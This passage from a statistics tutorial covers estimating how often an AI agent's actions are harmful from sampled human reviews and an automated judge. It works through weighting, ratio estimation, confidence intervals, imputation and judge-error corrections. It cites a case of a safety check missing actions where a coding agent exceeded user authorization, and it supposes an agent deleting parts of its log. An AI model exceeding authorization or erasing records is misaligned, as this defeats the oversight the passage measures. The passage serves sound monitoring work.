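The denominator estimates the number of actions in the log, which seems wasteful because the team already knows that number. In the stratified audit, using the estimate doesn't change the result, since 200 × 10 + 800 × 122.5 is exactly 100,000, the actual count.

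The two estimators differ when the number of reviews is random. Suppose software selects each of 100,000 actions for review independently with probability 1%, and selects 1,030, of which 1,020 are harmless. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the harmless share is 1,020 × 100 / 100,000, or 102%. The Hájek estimate is 1,020 / 1,030, or 99.0%. The standard error for the harmless share is 3.1 percentage points with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and 0.31 with the Hájek estimator.

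The choice of estimator hardly matters for the harm rate, because both standard errors are about 0.31 percentage points. An unusually large sample contains many more harmless actions than expected but, on average, less than one extra harmful action.

The Hájek estimator can even be slightly worse. Datta and Polson, following a standard textbook, list three situations that favor it:

- Outcomes are all close to their mean.
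- The sample size is random.
- Units with large outcomes have small selection probabilities.

A good harm audit reverses the last condition because it gives actions that are more likely to be harmful a higher probability of review. If software selected each flagged action independently with probability 10% and each unflagged one with probability 0.82%, the standard error would be 0.176 points for Horvitz–Thompson and 0.178 for Hájek. This is consistent with *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026), which describes the Hájek estimator's variance as generally, but not always, smaller.

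Simulations by Datta and Polson also suggest that the Hájek estimator's advantage over Horvitz–Thompson shrinks as the outcome becomes less common. Each trial had 100 cases, whose chances of being observed ranged from 1% to 99% and were unrelated to the outcomes. The mean squared error of Horvitz–Thompson was 4.3 times that of Hájek when the outcome's probability was between 60% and 90%, and 1.6 times when it was between 10% and 40%.

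A Bayesian estimator that ignores the selection probabilities had the lowest error in those trials. It adds one positive and one negative case to the observed ones, then takes the raw share of positives. This works only when selection is unrelated to the outcome. In the audit of the invented log, it would overestimate the rate at 83 / 1,002, or 8.3%. Datta and Polson found the same kind of upward bias when they made cases that were more likely to be positive easier to observe.

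### Rates per view, session or dollar

Many harm rates are defined as ratios. Let y_i now be the harm in unit i, such as the number of views a violating post received, and let x_i be the unit's exposure, such as the post's total views. The target is R = Z/X, where Z is the sum of y_i and X is the sum of x_i over the whole population.

An analyst who knows X can divide the estimated harm by it. Dobi and colleagues do this for segments of Pinterest whose total views they can count exactly from the logs. For other segments, they estimate both totals from the same sample and divide one by the other. According to Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005), Pierre-Simon Laplace was using a ratio estimator by 1820, and William Cochran introduced the method to sample surveys in 1940.

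Even when X is known, using the estimated denominator can reduce the variance. Suppose reviewers read 50 of the invented log's 5,000 sessions, chosen at random. By chance, these sessions are longer than average and contain 1,300 actions instead of the expected 1,000, of which 13 are harmful. Multiplying 13 by 100 and dividing by the known 100,000 actions gives 1.3%. Dividing 13 by the 1,300 actions reviewed gives 1.0%. If longer sessions contain proportionally more harmful actions, the second estimate is better because it corrects for the length of the sampled sessions.

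The ratio estimator is slightly biased. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates of the two totals, Ẑ and X̂, are each unbiased, but as Knaub points out in *Comparison of Model-Based to Design-Based Ratio Estimators*, dividing one unbiased estimator by another doesn't give an unbiased result. Suppose total harm is exactly 10 and the estimated exposure is 50 or 150 with equal probability, which averages to the true value of 100. The two possible ratios are 0.200 and 0.067, and they average 0.133 instead of 0.100 because underestimating the denominator changes the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount.

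More generally, the error of the ratio is

r − R = (Ẑ − R X̂) / X̂

The numerator averages zero, but it can be correlated with the denominator. Approximating 1/X̂ near the true X gives

bias ≈ [R × Var(X̂) − Cov(Ẑ, X̂)] / X²

For a given design, the variance and covariance on the right both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, and so does the bias. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) gives the same rate for the Hájek estimator. The standard error falls only as 1/√n, so the bias matters less as the sample grows. To this order of approximation, the bias is zero if harm rises in proportion to exposure.

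In the session example, suppose that session length has a mean and standard deviation of 20 actions, that harmful actions occur independently, and that long sessions contain no more of them than short ones. The last assumption is unfavorable to the ratio estimator.

| Sessions reviewed | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

With 50 sessions, the squared bias is about 0.3% of the mean squared error, so bias is rarely a reason to avoid a ratio. Variance matters more. Here, the standard error would be 0.32 points if we divided by the known total, compared with 0.35 for the ratio. If harm were proportional to session length, it would be 0.35 with the known total and 0.32 with the ratio. If the outcome also occurred in half of all actions, it would be 7.2 points with the known total and 1.6 with the ratio.

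### Ratio estimation in Medicaid audits

Norris compared the same two options for auditors who estimate how much a clinic claimed in error. The auditors know the amount of every claim but learn the disallowed amount only for claims in the sample. Simple expansion multiplies the sample's average disallowed amount by the total number of claims. Ratio estimation divides the sample's disallowed dollars by its claimed dollars, then multiplies the result by the known total claimed.

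Norris assumed that each claim is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and that every claim has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Under those assumptions, and if a normal approximation holds, ratio estimation is always more likely than not to have the smaller variance. That probability approaches 50% as the error rate falls toward zero, and 100% as the error rate rises to 100%, because the disallowed amounts then nearly equal the claimed amounts.

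Her variance formulas also show how much there is to gain. For a large population, the ratio's variance divided by that of simple expansion is roughly

(1 − p) / (1 − p × m² / q)

where p is the error rate, m the mean claim and q the mean squared claim. If the standard deviation of claims equals their mean, ratio estimation reduces the variance by a third at an error rate of 50%, but by only 0.5% at an error rate of 1%. For rare harm, an analyst might still prefer the ratio because it doesn't require a known total, but shouldn't expect much extra precision from it.

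The intervals are a bigger concern. Norris cites audit studies from 1977 and 2011 in which intervals based on ratio estimates had coverage below their stated confidence level, even when the data met the usual large-sample criteria. Audit data typically contain many zeros and a few large errors, so normal approximations can be poor under either method. She recommends simulating the planned audit under a range of error rates before starting. Her examples use simulated populations because real claims are confidential.

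### The variance of a ratio

Analysts usually approximate the variance of a ratio by treating it as a linear function of the two estimated totals, a method called linearization. It has four steps:

1. Replace the estimated denominator in the error formula by the true one, so that r − R ≈ (Ẑ − R X̂) / X.
2. Define a residual for each unit, d_i = y_i − R x_i. The numerator Ẑ − R X̂ is then the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total of the residuals, Σ A_i d_i / π_i.
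3. Use the variance formula for an estimated total: Var(r) ≈ Var(Σ A_i d_i / π_i) / X².
4. Replace the unknown R and X by their estimates, r and X̂.

Knaub stresses that the variable to consider is the residual rather than y_i. A ratio is precise when harm is nearly proportional to exposure, even if both vary widely between units.

For a rate per action, every x_i is 1. Subtracting the same r from each outcome doesn't change the spread within a stratum, so linearization gives the stratified variance formula again, with each S_h² now estimated from the audited actions:

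Var(r) = Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h − 1)

Here p_h is the harm rate among the reviewed actions in stratum h. For the audit of the invented log, the calculation is:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the log | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Harmful actions found | 80 of 200 | 2 of 800 |
| Contribution to the estimated rate (points) | 0.800 | 0.245 |
| Contribution to the variance | 0.00000043 | 0.00000297 |

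The variances sum to 0.0000034, and the square root gives a standard error of 0.185 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is 1.045% plus or minus 1.96 times 0.185 points, or 0.68% to 1.41%. It contains the true rate of 0.996%.

However, 87% of the estimated variance comes from the unflagged stratum, where reviewers found only two harmful actions. The usual interval for that stratum's harm rate runs from −0.10% to 0.60%. A harm rate can't be negative, so the normal approximation fails there.

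### Intervals when reviewers find little harm

As the simple random audit showed, the usual interval tends to be too low and too narrow when reviewers find few harmful actions, because its standard error is calculated from the estimated rate. If they find none, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%.

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead. It keeps every rate R for which the observed rate p satisfies

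|p − R| ≤ 1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n)

Solving for R gives the two limits:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The limits can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, and the upper limit stays above zero even if reviewers find no harm.

The exact interval, published by Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson in 1934, uses binomial probabilities without a normal approximation. Its upper limit is the rate at which a team would have a 2.5% chance of finding the number of harmful actions it found, or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate at which the team would have a 2.5% chance of finding that number or more. For independent reviews, the interval's coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it is often well above that, so the interval can be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% on average but falls somewhat below it at some rates.

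| Harmful actions found | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.76% | 0% to 0.74% |
| 2 of 800 | −0.10% to 0.60% | 0.07% to 0.91% | 0.03% to 0.90% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

For a simple random audit of 1,000 actions from the invented log, the Wilson interval would contain the true rate about 96% of the time, compared with 93% for the usual interval.

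Even when reviewers find no harmful actions, the sample gives an upper limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is R, the chance that n independent reviews all come back clean is (1 − R)^n. Setting this to 5% gives R ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. If none of 500 reviewed unflagged actions is harmful, the harm rate among all unflagged actions could still be as high as about 0.6%. The exact interval in the table has a slightly higher upper limit because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.

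A rate of 0.6% in the unflagged stratum would mean the judge missed almost 590 harmful actions, three times the actual number. The team would need 3,000 clean reviews to lower the limit to 0.1%. If reviewers read whole sessions, n should be the effective sample size. With a design effect of 2.9, 500 clean reviews count as about 172, and the limit rises to 1.7%.

### Combining the strata

The analyst still needs one interval for the whole log. One method starts with a separate Wilson interval for each stratum. The analyst multiplies the distance from each stratum's estimated rate to its upper limit by the stratum's share of the log, then squares these products, sums them, and takes the square root. Adding the result to the overall estimate gives the overall upper limit. For the overall lower limit, the analyst repeats the calculation with the distances to the strata's lower limits and subtracts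 the result from the overall estimate.

For 80 of 200 flagged actions, the Wilson interval is 33.5% to 46.9%, and for 2 of 800 unflagged ones it is 0.07% to 0.91%. The combined upper limit is

1.045 + √((0.02 × 6.9)² + (0.98 × 0.66)²) = 1.70%

and the lower limit is 0.82%. The following table shows how both intervals for the whole log change with the number of harmful unflagged actions found, if the number of harmful flagged ones stays at 80:

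| Harmful unflagged actions found | Share of audits | Estimated rate | Usual interval | Combined Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80% | 0.67% to 0.93% | 0.67% to 1.29% |
| 1 | 32% | 0.92% | 0.65% to 1.19% | 0.76% to 1.51% |
| 2 | 26% | 1.05% | 0.68% to 1.41% | 0.82% to 1.70% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.17% | 0.73% to 1.60% | 0.89% to 1.89% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.29% | 0.80% to 1.78% | 0.96% to 2.07% |

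When reviewers find no harmful unflagged actions, the usual interval is at its narrowest and excludes the true rate. With variation in the flagged sample also included, the usual interval contains the true rate in only about 83% of audits. This falls to about 63% with an equal split of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged reviews, because 37% of such audits find no harm among the unflagged actions. The combined Wilson interval for the 200/800 split contains the true rate in about 95% of audits.

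The analyst needs to treat the strata separately. Suppose the analyst instead puts the overall estimate into a single Wilson formula, with the sample size that would produce the estimated standard error. If reviewers found no harmful unflagged actions, the interval would be 0.68% to 0.94%, hardly better than the usual one, because the zero estimated variance in the unflagged stratum makes the sample look much larger than it is.

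Bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the audited actions and measures how much the estimate varies, has the same weakness. If the original sample contains no harmful unflagged actions, none of the new samples will either. Dobi and colleagues use bootstrapping at Pinterest because a few items with large weights can make the linearized interval unreliable. They also check whether a handful of violations dominates an estimate.

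Norris describes the same problem for audits that find no incorrect claims, where the estimated margin of error is zero. She suggests calculating an exact confidence limit for the error rate and using it in the variance formula. She calls it a lower limit, but the lower limit is zero when no errors are found, so the calculation needs the upper limit.

### A miss rate from 52 actions

Small counts also make error rates uncertain when the event is fairly common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automated check meant to block dangerous actions by the company's coding agent missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The post doesn't give the number of misses, but 9 of 52 is the closest match.

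For 9 misses in 52, the Wilson interval is 9% to 30% and the exact interval is 8% to 30%, so the check could miss anywhere from about one dangerous action in eleven to almost one in three. The same post gives a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. If that means about 40 false alarms, the Wilson interval is roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, which makes the false alarm rate a much more precise estimate than the miss rate.

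These intervals also assume that the 52 cases are a random sample of the agent's dangerous actions. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed could not enter the set. If the check misses those more often, the true miss rate could be above 30%.

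## Filling in unreviewed outcomes with a model

Instead of weighting the reviewed actions, an analyst can impute an outcome for each unreviewed one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a model on the audited actions that relates harm to information recorded for every action, such as the judge's verdict and the tool used.
2. Use the model to predict a probability of harm for each unreviewed action.
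3. Add these probabilities to the number of harmful actions that reviewers found.
4. Divide the total by the number of actions in the log.

If p_i is the predicted probability for action i, the estimated harm rate is

r = (1/N) × (Σ y_i over audited actions + Σ p_i over unreviewed actions)

The simplest useful model for the invented log has one harm rate for flagged actions and another for unflagged ones. From the 80 harmful actions in 200 flagged reviews and the 2 in 800 unflagged ones, it predicts 40% for each of the 1,800 unreviewed flagged actions and 0.25% for each of the 97,200 unreviewed unflagged ones. The estimated number of harmful actions is

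82 + 1,800 × 0.40 + 97,200 × 0.0025 = 1,045

This number equals the weighting estimate because the model uses the observed rate in each stratum. The two methods can differ when the model uses more information, assumes a particular relationship between score and harm, or includes data from an earlier audit. Any of these changes can make the estimate more precise but can also bias it.

*A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) describes the same procedure for surveys in which some people skip a question. The procedure is convenient because anyone can analyze the completed data with the usual survey weights.

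### How prediction errors become bias

The true number of harmful actions is the number among audited actions plus the number among unreviewed ones. If the reviewers' labels are right, the audited part cancels when we subtract the truth from the estimate:

r − R = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i) over unreviewed actions

If M actions are unreviewed, this sum is M times their mean prediction error, so

r − R = (M/N) × mean prediction error among unreviewed actions

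The bias is the average of this quantity over repetitions. In the invented log, 99% of actions are unreviewed, so nearly all of the mean prediction error carries over to the estimate. With 10,000 reviews, 90% of it would still carry over.

Dagdoug and Haziza split the error of an imputed survey estimate into three parts: sampling error, chance variation in the missing answers, and error in the fitted model. A team with a complete log has no sampling error in this sense. Chance variation is small, since an estimate that used the correct probability for every action would typically miss by only 0.025 percentage points. Error in the fitted model is larger, because estimating the two rates from 1,000 labels adds a typical error of about 0.17 points. Logging more actions doesn't reduce that error.

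Small prediction errors matter most in the unflagged stratum because it is the largest. If predictions there are 0.1 percentage points too low on average, the estimated rate falls by about 0.1 points. Predictions for flagged actions would have to be 5.4 points too low on average to lower the estimate by the same amount. For a rate per view, each item's prediction error is also weighted by its views.

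### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

A model is calibrated on average for a group of actions if its predicted probabilities add up to the number of harmful actions in that group. The bias depends only on this total, and not on whether the model can tell which actions are harmful. After the audit of the invented log, 914 harmful actions remain among the 99,000 unreviewed ones: 720 flagged and 194 unflagged. Four sets of predictions give these results:

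| Prediction for each unreviewed action | Predicted harmful actions | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.923% for every action | 914 | 0.996% |
| 40% if flagged, 0.2% if not | 914 | 0.996% |
| Harmful if flagged, harmless if not | 1,800 | 1.882% |
| Harmless for every action | 0 | 0.082% |

Predicting that every action is harmless is right 99.1% of the time, the highest accuracy that yes-or-no predictions based on the flag can reach, but it gives less than a tenth of the true rate. Assigning every action a 0.923% probability of harm gives exactly the right rate, although it doesn't help identify which actions are harmful.

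Rounding the probabilities in the second row to yes or no also produces the last row, because both 40% and 0.2% round down to zero. If about half of all actions were harmful, the errors from rounding up and rounding down would partly cancel, but when harm is rare, almost every probability rounds down. Lowering the cutoff to 30% would count all 1,800 unreviewed flagged actions as harmful, making the estimate nearly double the true rate. The simplest solution is to use the probabilities without rounding them.

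The model also has to be calibrated for the unreviewed actions, which can differ greatly from the audited ones. A model that ignored the flag would predict 8.2% for every action, the same overestimate that comes from leaving out the weights. The model should therefore include everything that determined the audit probabilities.

Prediction errors that cancel across the whole log can still distort the rate for part of it. Using the 0.923% prediction, the team would estimate that 4.8% of flagged actions are harmful, although the true figure is 40%.

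### An out-of-date model

Suppose a team fitted its model last month, when 0.2% of unflagged actions were harmful. This month, the agent again takes 100,000 actions and the judge again flags 2,000. To save time, reviewers check only 200 flagged actions, of which 80 are harmful, and the team uses last month's model for the rest. The estimate is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.996%

But a software update has introduced a kind of harm that the judge doesn't recognize, and 0.6% of unflagged actions are now harmful. The true rate is

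0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.6% = 1.388%

The predictions are 0.4 points too low on average for 98% of the log, so by the bias formula the estimate is 0.98 × 0.4 ≈ 0.39 points too low.

The analyst can't detect the problem from the unreviewed data, because the number of flags, the distribution of scores and the mix of tools can all look the same as last month. The estimate also appears more precise than one from a full audit. If the analyst treats the 0.2% as known, the standard error is 0.07 points instead of 0.17, because the old model has replaced the reviews that contributed most of the variance. The resulting 95% interval, 0.87% to 1.12%, excludes the true rate.

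The team could discover that the model is wrong only by labeling more unflagged actions, and even 800 new labels might not be enough. Reviewers would find an average of 4.8 harmful actions among those 800, compared with the 1.6 the old model predicts. If the team rejected the old model after finding five or more, it would detect the change only about half the time.

Old data caused a similar problem in estimates of household consumption and poverty in Mozambique. Tzavidis, Perfetti Villa and Chasiotis, writing in The Survey Statistician (2026), combined a 2019/20 household survey with census records to estimate both for each district. When they replaced the 2017 census with the 2007 one, the results agreed less well with the survey's direct estimates. In some areas, especially cities, the model made people look poorer than they were. The researchers could detect this because the survey gave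 reliable direct estimates for whole provinces, but a team that stops reviewing unflagged actions has no such estimates to check its model against.

### Multiple imputation

If an analyst treats the model's predictions as reviewed outcomes, the standard error is zero for this log's error rate and about 0.03 percentage points for the future error rate. Both are far too small, because 99,000 of the outcomes are predictions based on only 1,000 labels.

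Multiple imputation, which Rubin set out in a 1987 book, measures the missing uncertainty by completing the log several times. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a plausible harm rate for each stratum, given what reviewers found.
2. Use those rates to draw a yes or no at random for every unreviewed action.
3. Calculate the harm rate of the completed log.

For step 1, the analyst needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the audit. A common choice for proportions is the Jeffreys prior, which adds very little information. Little recommends intervals based on it or on a uniform prior over the usual interval for small samples. Five rounds for the invented log might look like this:

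| Round | Flagged rate drawn | Unflagged rate drawn | Harmful actions in completed log | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.13% | 870 | 0.87% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.17% | 980 | 0.98% |
| 3 | 36% | 0.36% | 1,100 | 1.10% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.31% | 1,170 | 1.17% |
| 5 | 40% | 0.59% | 1,380 | 1.38% |

The combined estimate is the average of the five rates, 1.10%. Rubin's rule for its variance uses two quantities. W is the average variance that an analyst would calculate from each completed log separately. B is the variance between rounds:

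B = Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1)

Here r_k is the rate in round k, r̄ the average rate, and K the number of rounds. The total variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/K) × B

The term 1/K allows for the use of a limited number of rounds. In squared percentage points, W is 0.0011 and B is 0.0377, so

T = 0.0011 + 1.2 × 0.0377 = 0.046

The standard error is the square root, 0.22 points, more than six times the standard error computed from a single completed log. If the target is only the rate in this log, W is zero, but almost all the uncertainty remains. With five rounds, B is itself uncertain, so the interval should extend more than 1.96 standard errors on each side. Running hundreds of rounds largely removes the uncertainty in B.

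The analyst has to draw new rates in every round. If she kept them at 40% and 0.25% and redrew only the outcomes, the harm rate would vary between rounds by about 0.026 points. This would leave out most of the uncertainty, which comes from having found only two harmful unflagged actions.

Multiple imputation can't reveal an error that all the rounds share. If last month's model estimates the unflagged rate at about 0.2% with little uncertainty, every round will use a rate close to 0.2%, and the results will be similar even if that rate is wrong.

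Random draws also help with quantities that aren't simple averages, such as the share of sessions containing at least one harmful action. Adding up the probabilities in a typical 20-action session gives about 0.2 harmful actions, but the analyst can't determine from that sum whether the session contains any. With random draws, the analyst can count the sessions with at least one action drawn as harmful. But the draws must reproduce how harmful actions cluster within sessions. Drawing each action independently at the true rate of 1% would make about 18% of sessions harmful, even if all the harm were actually in 1% of them.

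### Copying labels from similar actions

Some statistical agencies fill gaps by copying answers from a similar respondent, called a donor. *Nearest neighbour ratio imputation with incomplete multinomial outcome in survey sampling* (Gao, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) studies this method for a US Census Bureau survey of service businesses. Many firms report their total expenses but not the breakdown. The method finds a donor in the same group with similar total expenses, then applies the donor's percentage breakdown to the incomplete record. Good prediction models for each expense item would be hard to build because firms often report zeros and little other information is available.

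For an AI audit, the analyst could match each unreviewed action to a "donor", the reviewed action with the same tool and the closest score, and copy the donor's label. If reviewers also recorded the type and severity of harm, copying these from the same donor would keep the combination realistic. Because some donors are harmful, this method can label some unreviewed actions harmful, whereas rounding every probability to zero would label none. But each reviewed unflagged action would be the donor for about 120 others on average, so the estimate would depend heavily on which tools and scores the two harmful ones happened to have.

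Donor imputation still requires labels to be missing at random and reviewed actions to cover the same range as unreviewed ones. It also needs its own variance calculation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which multiple imputation with this kind of donor consistently underestimated the variance.

### The dispute over relying on models

Richard Royall argued for prediction in 1970, starting from the observation that once some outcomes are known, estimating a total means predicting the rest. Valliant (2025), in *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling*, calls this a breakthrough. Valliant also wrote a book on the approach with Royall and Alan Dorfman.

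Supporters of prediction argue that inference should be based on the sample the team actually has. They reason that the random numbers used to select it contain no information about the harm rate, so averaging over all the samples that might have been selected can give a misleading answer for this one. Suppose a simple random audit of 1,000 actions includes 28 flagged ones instead of the expected 20. About one audit in twenty will include at least that many. Among samples with exactly 28, the average estimate is 1.31%, compared with a true rate of 0.996%. The simple estimator is unbiased over all samples, but the analyst can see that this sample contains too many flagged actions and can correct for it.

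According to *The Third Controversy*, an account of the debate, Royall thought statisticians should build a realistic model of the population, design a sample to estimate the model's parameters, and base all their conclusions on those estimates. Under this approach, random selection is optional. Dorfman (2012) notes in *Discussion* that supporters of prediction sometimes prefer samples deliberately chosen to match the population's known characteristics.

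Morris Hansen, who had helped make random sampling standard at the US Census Bureau, feared that people would stop using it. In 1983, he, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping published a simulation in which a small error in the model caused an important bias in the estimate. Valliant notes that everyone in the simulated sample responded and that the selection method caused no problem, so the bias came from the model. Smith (2012) says that in the paper's business example, the model appeared to fit well but gave misleading results.

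When a model is biased, larger samples can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true rate. Suppose the model has a fixed bias of 0.1 percentage points. If the standard error is 0.3 points, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 94% of the time. If more reviews reduce the standard error to 0.05 points, coverage falls to 48%.

Critics replied that the 1983 paper had tested poor modeling practice. Dorfman calls the paper naive and misleading, and says it showed only that inference goes wrong with "half-baked diagnostics". He points to a counter-study in the book he wrote with Valliant and Royall. He recommends checking models more carefully, ideally with automated tools.

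That remedy works only if the error shows up in the labels. In the invented log, a model that predicted no harm among unflagged actions would put the overall rate 0.2 percentage points too low. But about 20% of audits that reviewed 800 unflagged actions would find no harmful ones, and so no evidence of the error. When harm is rare, it is therefore hard to address the concern Hansen and his colleagues raised with better diagnostics alone.

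Valliant (2022), in *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*, writes the competing estimators side by side. In the notation used here, they are

model-based total = Σ p_i over all actions + Σ (y_i − p_i) over audited actions

model-assisted total = Σ p_i over all actions + Σ (y_i − p_i) / π_i over audited actions

The model-based total is the imputation estimate from the start of this section, written differently. If reviewers find a harmful unflagged action to which the model assigned a probability of harm near zero, the model-based total rises by about 1 unless the analyst refits the model, while the model-assisted total rises by about 122.5 because that action also represents errors among unreviewed actions.

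### Little's compromise

Little recommends Bayesian models that also perform well over repeated random samples. Such a model should include the strata and audit probabilities as predictors and allow for similarity between actions in the same session. The analyst can then use a flexible model while keeping the information in the random design.

Little argues that model-based conclusions can be right even if all models are wrong. The damage depends on the kind of error and on how the team selected the sample. Little also warns against judging methods by their stated assumptions. He asked a class of PhD students to choose between two identical intervals, a standard one based on the t distribution and a Bayesian one with a particular prior. Two-thirds preferred the standard interval because it seemed to require fewer assumptions.

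Little also thinks statisticians often fix the wrong thing when a small group has a large weight. They may reduce the weight to stabilize the estimate, even though the group's share of the population is known. He would keep the share and use data from similar groups to improve the estimate for the group. In the invented log, the weight of 122.5 is correct, but a count of 2 in 800 gives a poor estimate of the unflagged rate.

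Dorfman points out that when Little's models reflect the sampling design, the weighted prediction errors can add up to zero. The model-based and model-assisted estimates are then the same in large samples, as with the two-rate model above. Little's preferred models could be chosen before seeing any data, so Dorfman asks what an analyst should do when such a model gives different results from another plausible one. Smith wants more evidence from business surveys before statistical agencies make the change.

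In practice, the positions overlap. In *Models in the Practice of Survey Sampling (Revisited)*, Kalton (2002) calls design-based inference the standard for large surveys but says some reliance on models is necessary. A team that can randomly review unflagged actions has little reason to depend on a model for the overall error rate. The dispute matters more when some outcomes are missing for reasons the team doesn't control.

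### Machine learning and missing answers

In 2026, The Survey Statistician asked David Haziza and Roderick Little whether machine learning can effectively reduce the bias caused by people not answering surveys. Haziza said yes, with caveats, and Little said no.

Haziza argued that flexible methods can find relationships that a simple model would miss, including combinations of factors that the analyst didn't think to specify. But the variables recorded for everyone have to include ones related to both the outcome and the chance of responding. If the important ones are missing, no algorithm can remove all the bias.

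He also warned that flexible methods usually need larger samples and make valid intervals harder to calculate. Dagdoug and Haziza explain why. When the number of labels quadruples, the standard error halves, and the error from fitting a correct simple model typically does too. With a more flexible method, the fitting error may shrink more slowly. Suppose halving the bias takes 16 times as many labels. If the bias is half a standard error with 1,000 labels, it will be a full standard error with 16,000, and the coverage of a 95% interval will fall from about 92% to 83%.

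Using the same labels to train the model and calculate the estimate can cause further problems. In *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) note that even bootstrapping may fail to measure the uncertainty correctly. They recommend changing the estimator so that prediction errors affect it less, which is also the purpose of combining predictions with audit corrections.

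Little argued that machine learning relies on assumptions. An algorithm trained on people who answered has to assume something about those who didn't, usually that their answers are missing at random. Adding every available variable can also make estimates worse, because a variable that predicts who responds but is unrelated to the outcome increases their variance without reducing their bias.

He was also concerned that most machine-learning methods produce a best prediction but not the full range of plausible outcomes that multiple imputation requires. He suggested building these methods into complete statistical models, and favored Bayesian methods that average many decision trees.

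Haziza and Little agree that the main limitation is unrecorded differences between respondents and nonrespondents, which can't be detected from the observed data. In a randomized AI audit, this problem arises mainly where verdicts are missing.

### Small groups and gaps in the data

Models are most useful when a group is too small to have many reviews. Suppose the invented log contains 500 actions with a rarely used tool, of which the judge flagged 50. Reviewers have checked five of the 500, chosen at random, and found no harm. The Wilson interval for this tool is 0% to 43%, which is almost useless. If flags mean the same for this tool as for others, the model predicts a rate of

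0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 0.25% = 4.2%

The analyst can combine this prediction with the tool's own reviews:

estimate = (n × observed rate + k × predicted rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of reviews for the tool, and k measures how much the analyst trusts the prediction. If harm rates for other tools are usually close to their predictions, k should be large. The prediction has less influence on the estimate as the number of reviews grows. With k = 45, five reviews that find no harm give an estimate of 3.8%. If the tool had 155 reviews and 10% of those actions were harmful, the estimate would be 8.7%.

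Statistical agencies call this small area estimation. The Mozambique survey covered 13,656 households in 154 districts, or about 89 per district. The model used information from all districts but let each one differ from the general pattern. When the model used the recent census, its estimates ranked districts and provinces much as the direct estimates did.

The model may hide the most unusual groups. Smith points out that many small areas contain no businesses, while others contain one enormous business, so smoothing the figures across areas misrepresents them. Likewise, one customer might use an agent in a way that causes far more harm than its flags suggest. Dorfman notes that few projects can check whether the intervals for small areas have the right coverage. Agencies rely on models most where they have the least data to test them, and he thinks agencies need a way to recognize when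 the data are insufficient.

Models can also fill gaps that no sampling design can prevent, such as actions that reviewers can't judge or that never entered the log. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 audited actions had no verdict, so the share that were harmful could be anywhere from 0.9% to 5.9%. Suppose the judge flagged 10 of the 50, and a model predicts a 40% chance of harm for flagged actions and 0.2% for unflagged ones. If actions without verdicts are otherwise like the rest, the model adds 4.1 expected harmful actions to the 9 that reviewers found, which gives an estimate of 1.3%.

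But a verdict may be missing because something went wrong, for example if the agent deleted part of the record. For such cases, Little recommends repeating the calculation under different assumptions, which is called a sensitivity analysis. If actions without verdicts were twice as likely to be harmful as the model predicts, the estimate would rise to 1.7%. The team should report both figures, along with the upper limit of 5.9%, because its data can't show which assumption is right.

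## Correcting an automated judge by its error rates

An imputation model predicts a label for each unreviewed action, whereas an older method from epidemiology uses the judge's known error rates to correct only the overall flag rate. If the error rates stay the same, a team can measure them once and correct any number of later logs without further reviews. But error rates are hard to measure precisely when harm is rare, and they can change from one agent to another.

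### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for language models that judge other models' outputs.

Let q be the flag rate and R the true harm rate. The judge flags a share s of harmful actions (its sensitivity) and a share f of harmless ones (its false positive rate, which is one minus its specificity). Every flag falls on either a harmful action or a harmless one, so

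q = s × R + f × (1 − R)

Collecting the terms that contain R gives q = f + (s − f) × R, and solving for R gives the estimate

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the invented log, the judge flags 2% of all actions, 80.3% of harmful ones and 1.21% of harmless ones. The correction returns the true rate of 0.996%, but only because these error rates come from the complete table, which no real team would have. Other error rates give other answers from the same 2,000 flags:

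| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80.3% | 1.51% |
| 1.21% | 80.3% | 0.996% |
| 1.6% | 80.3% | 0.51% |
| 1.21% | 70% | 1.15% |
| 1.21% | 90% | 0.89% |

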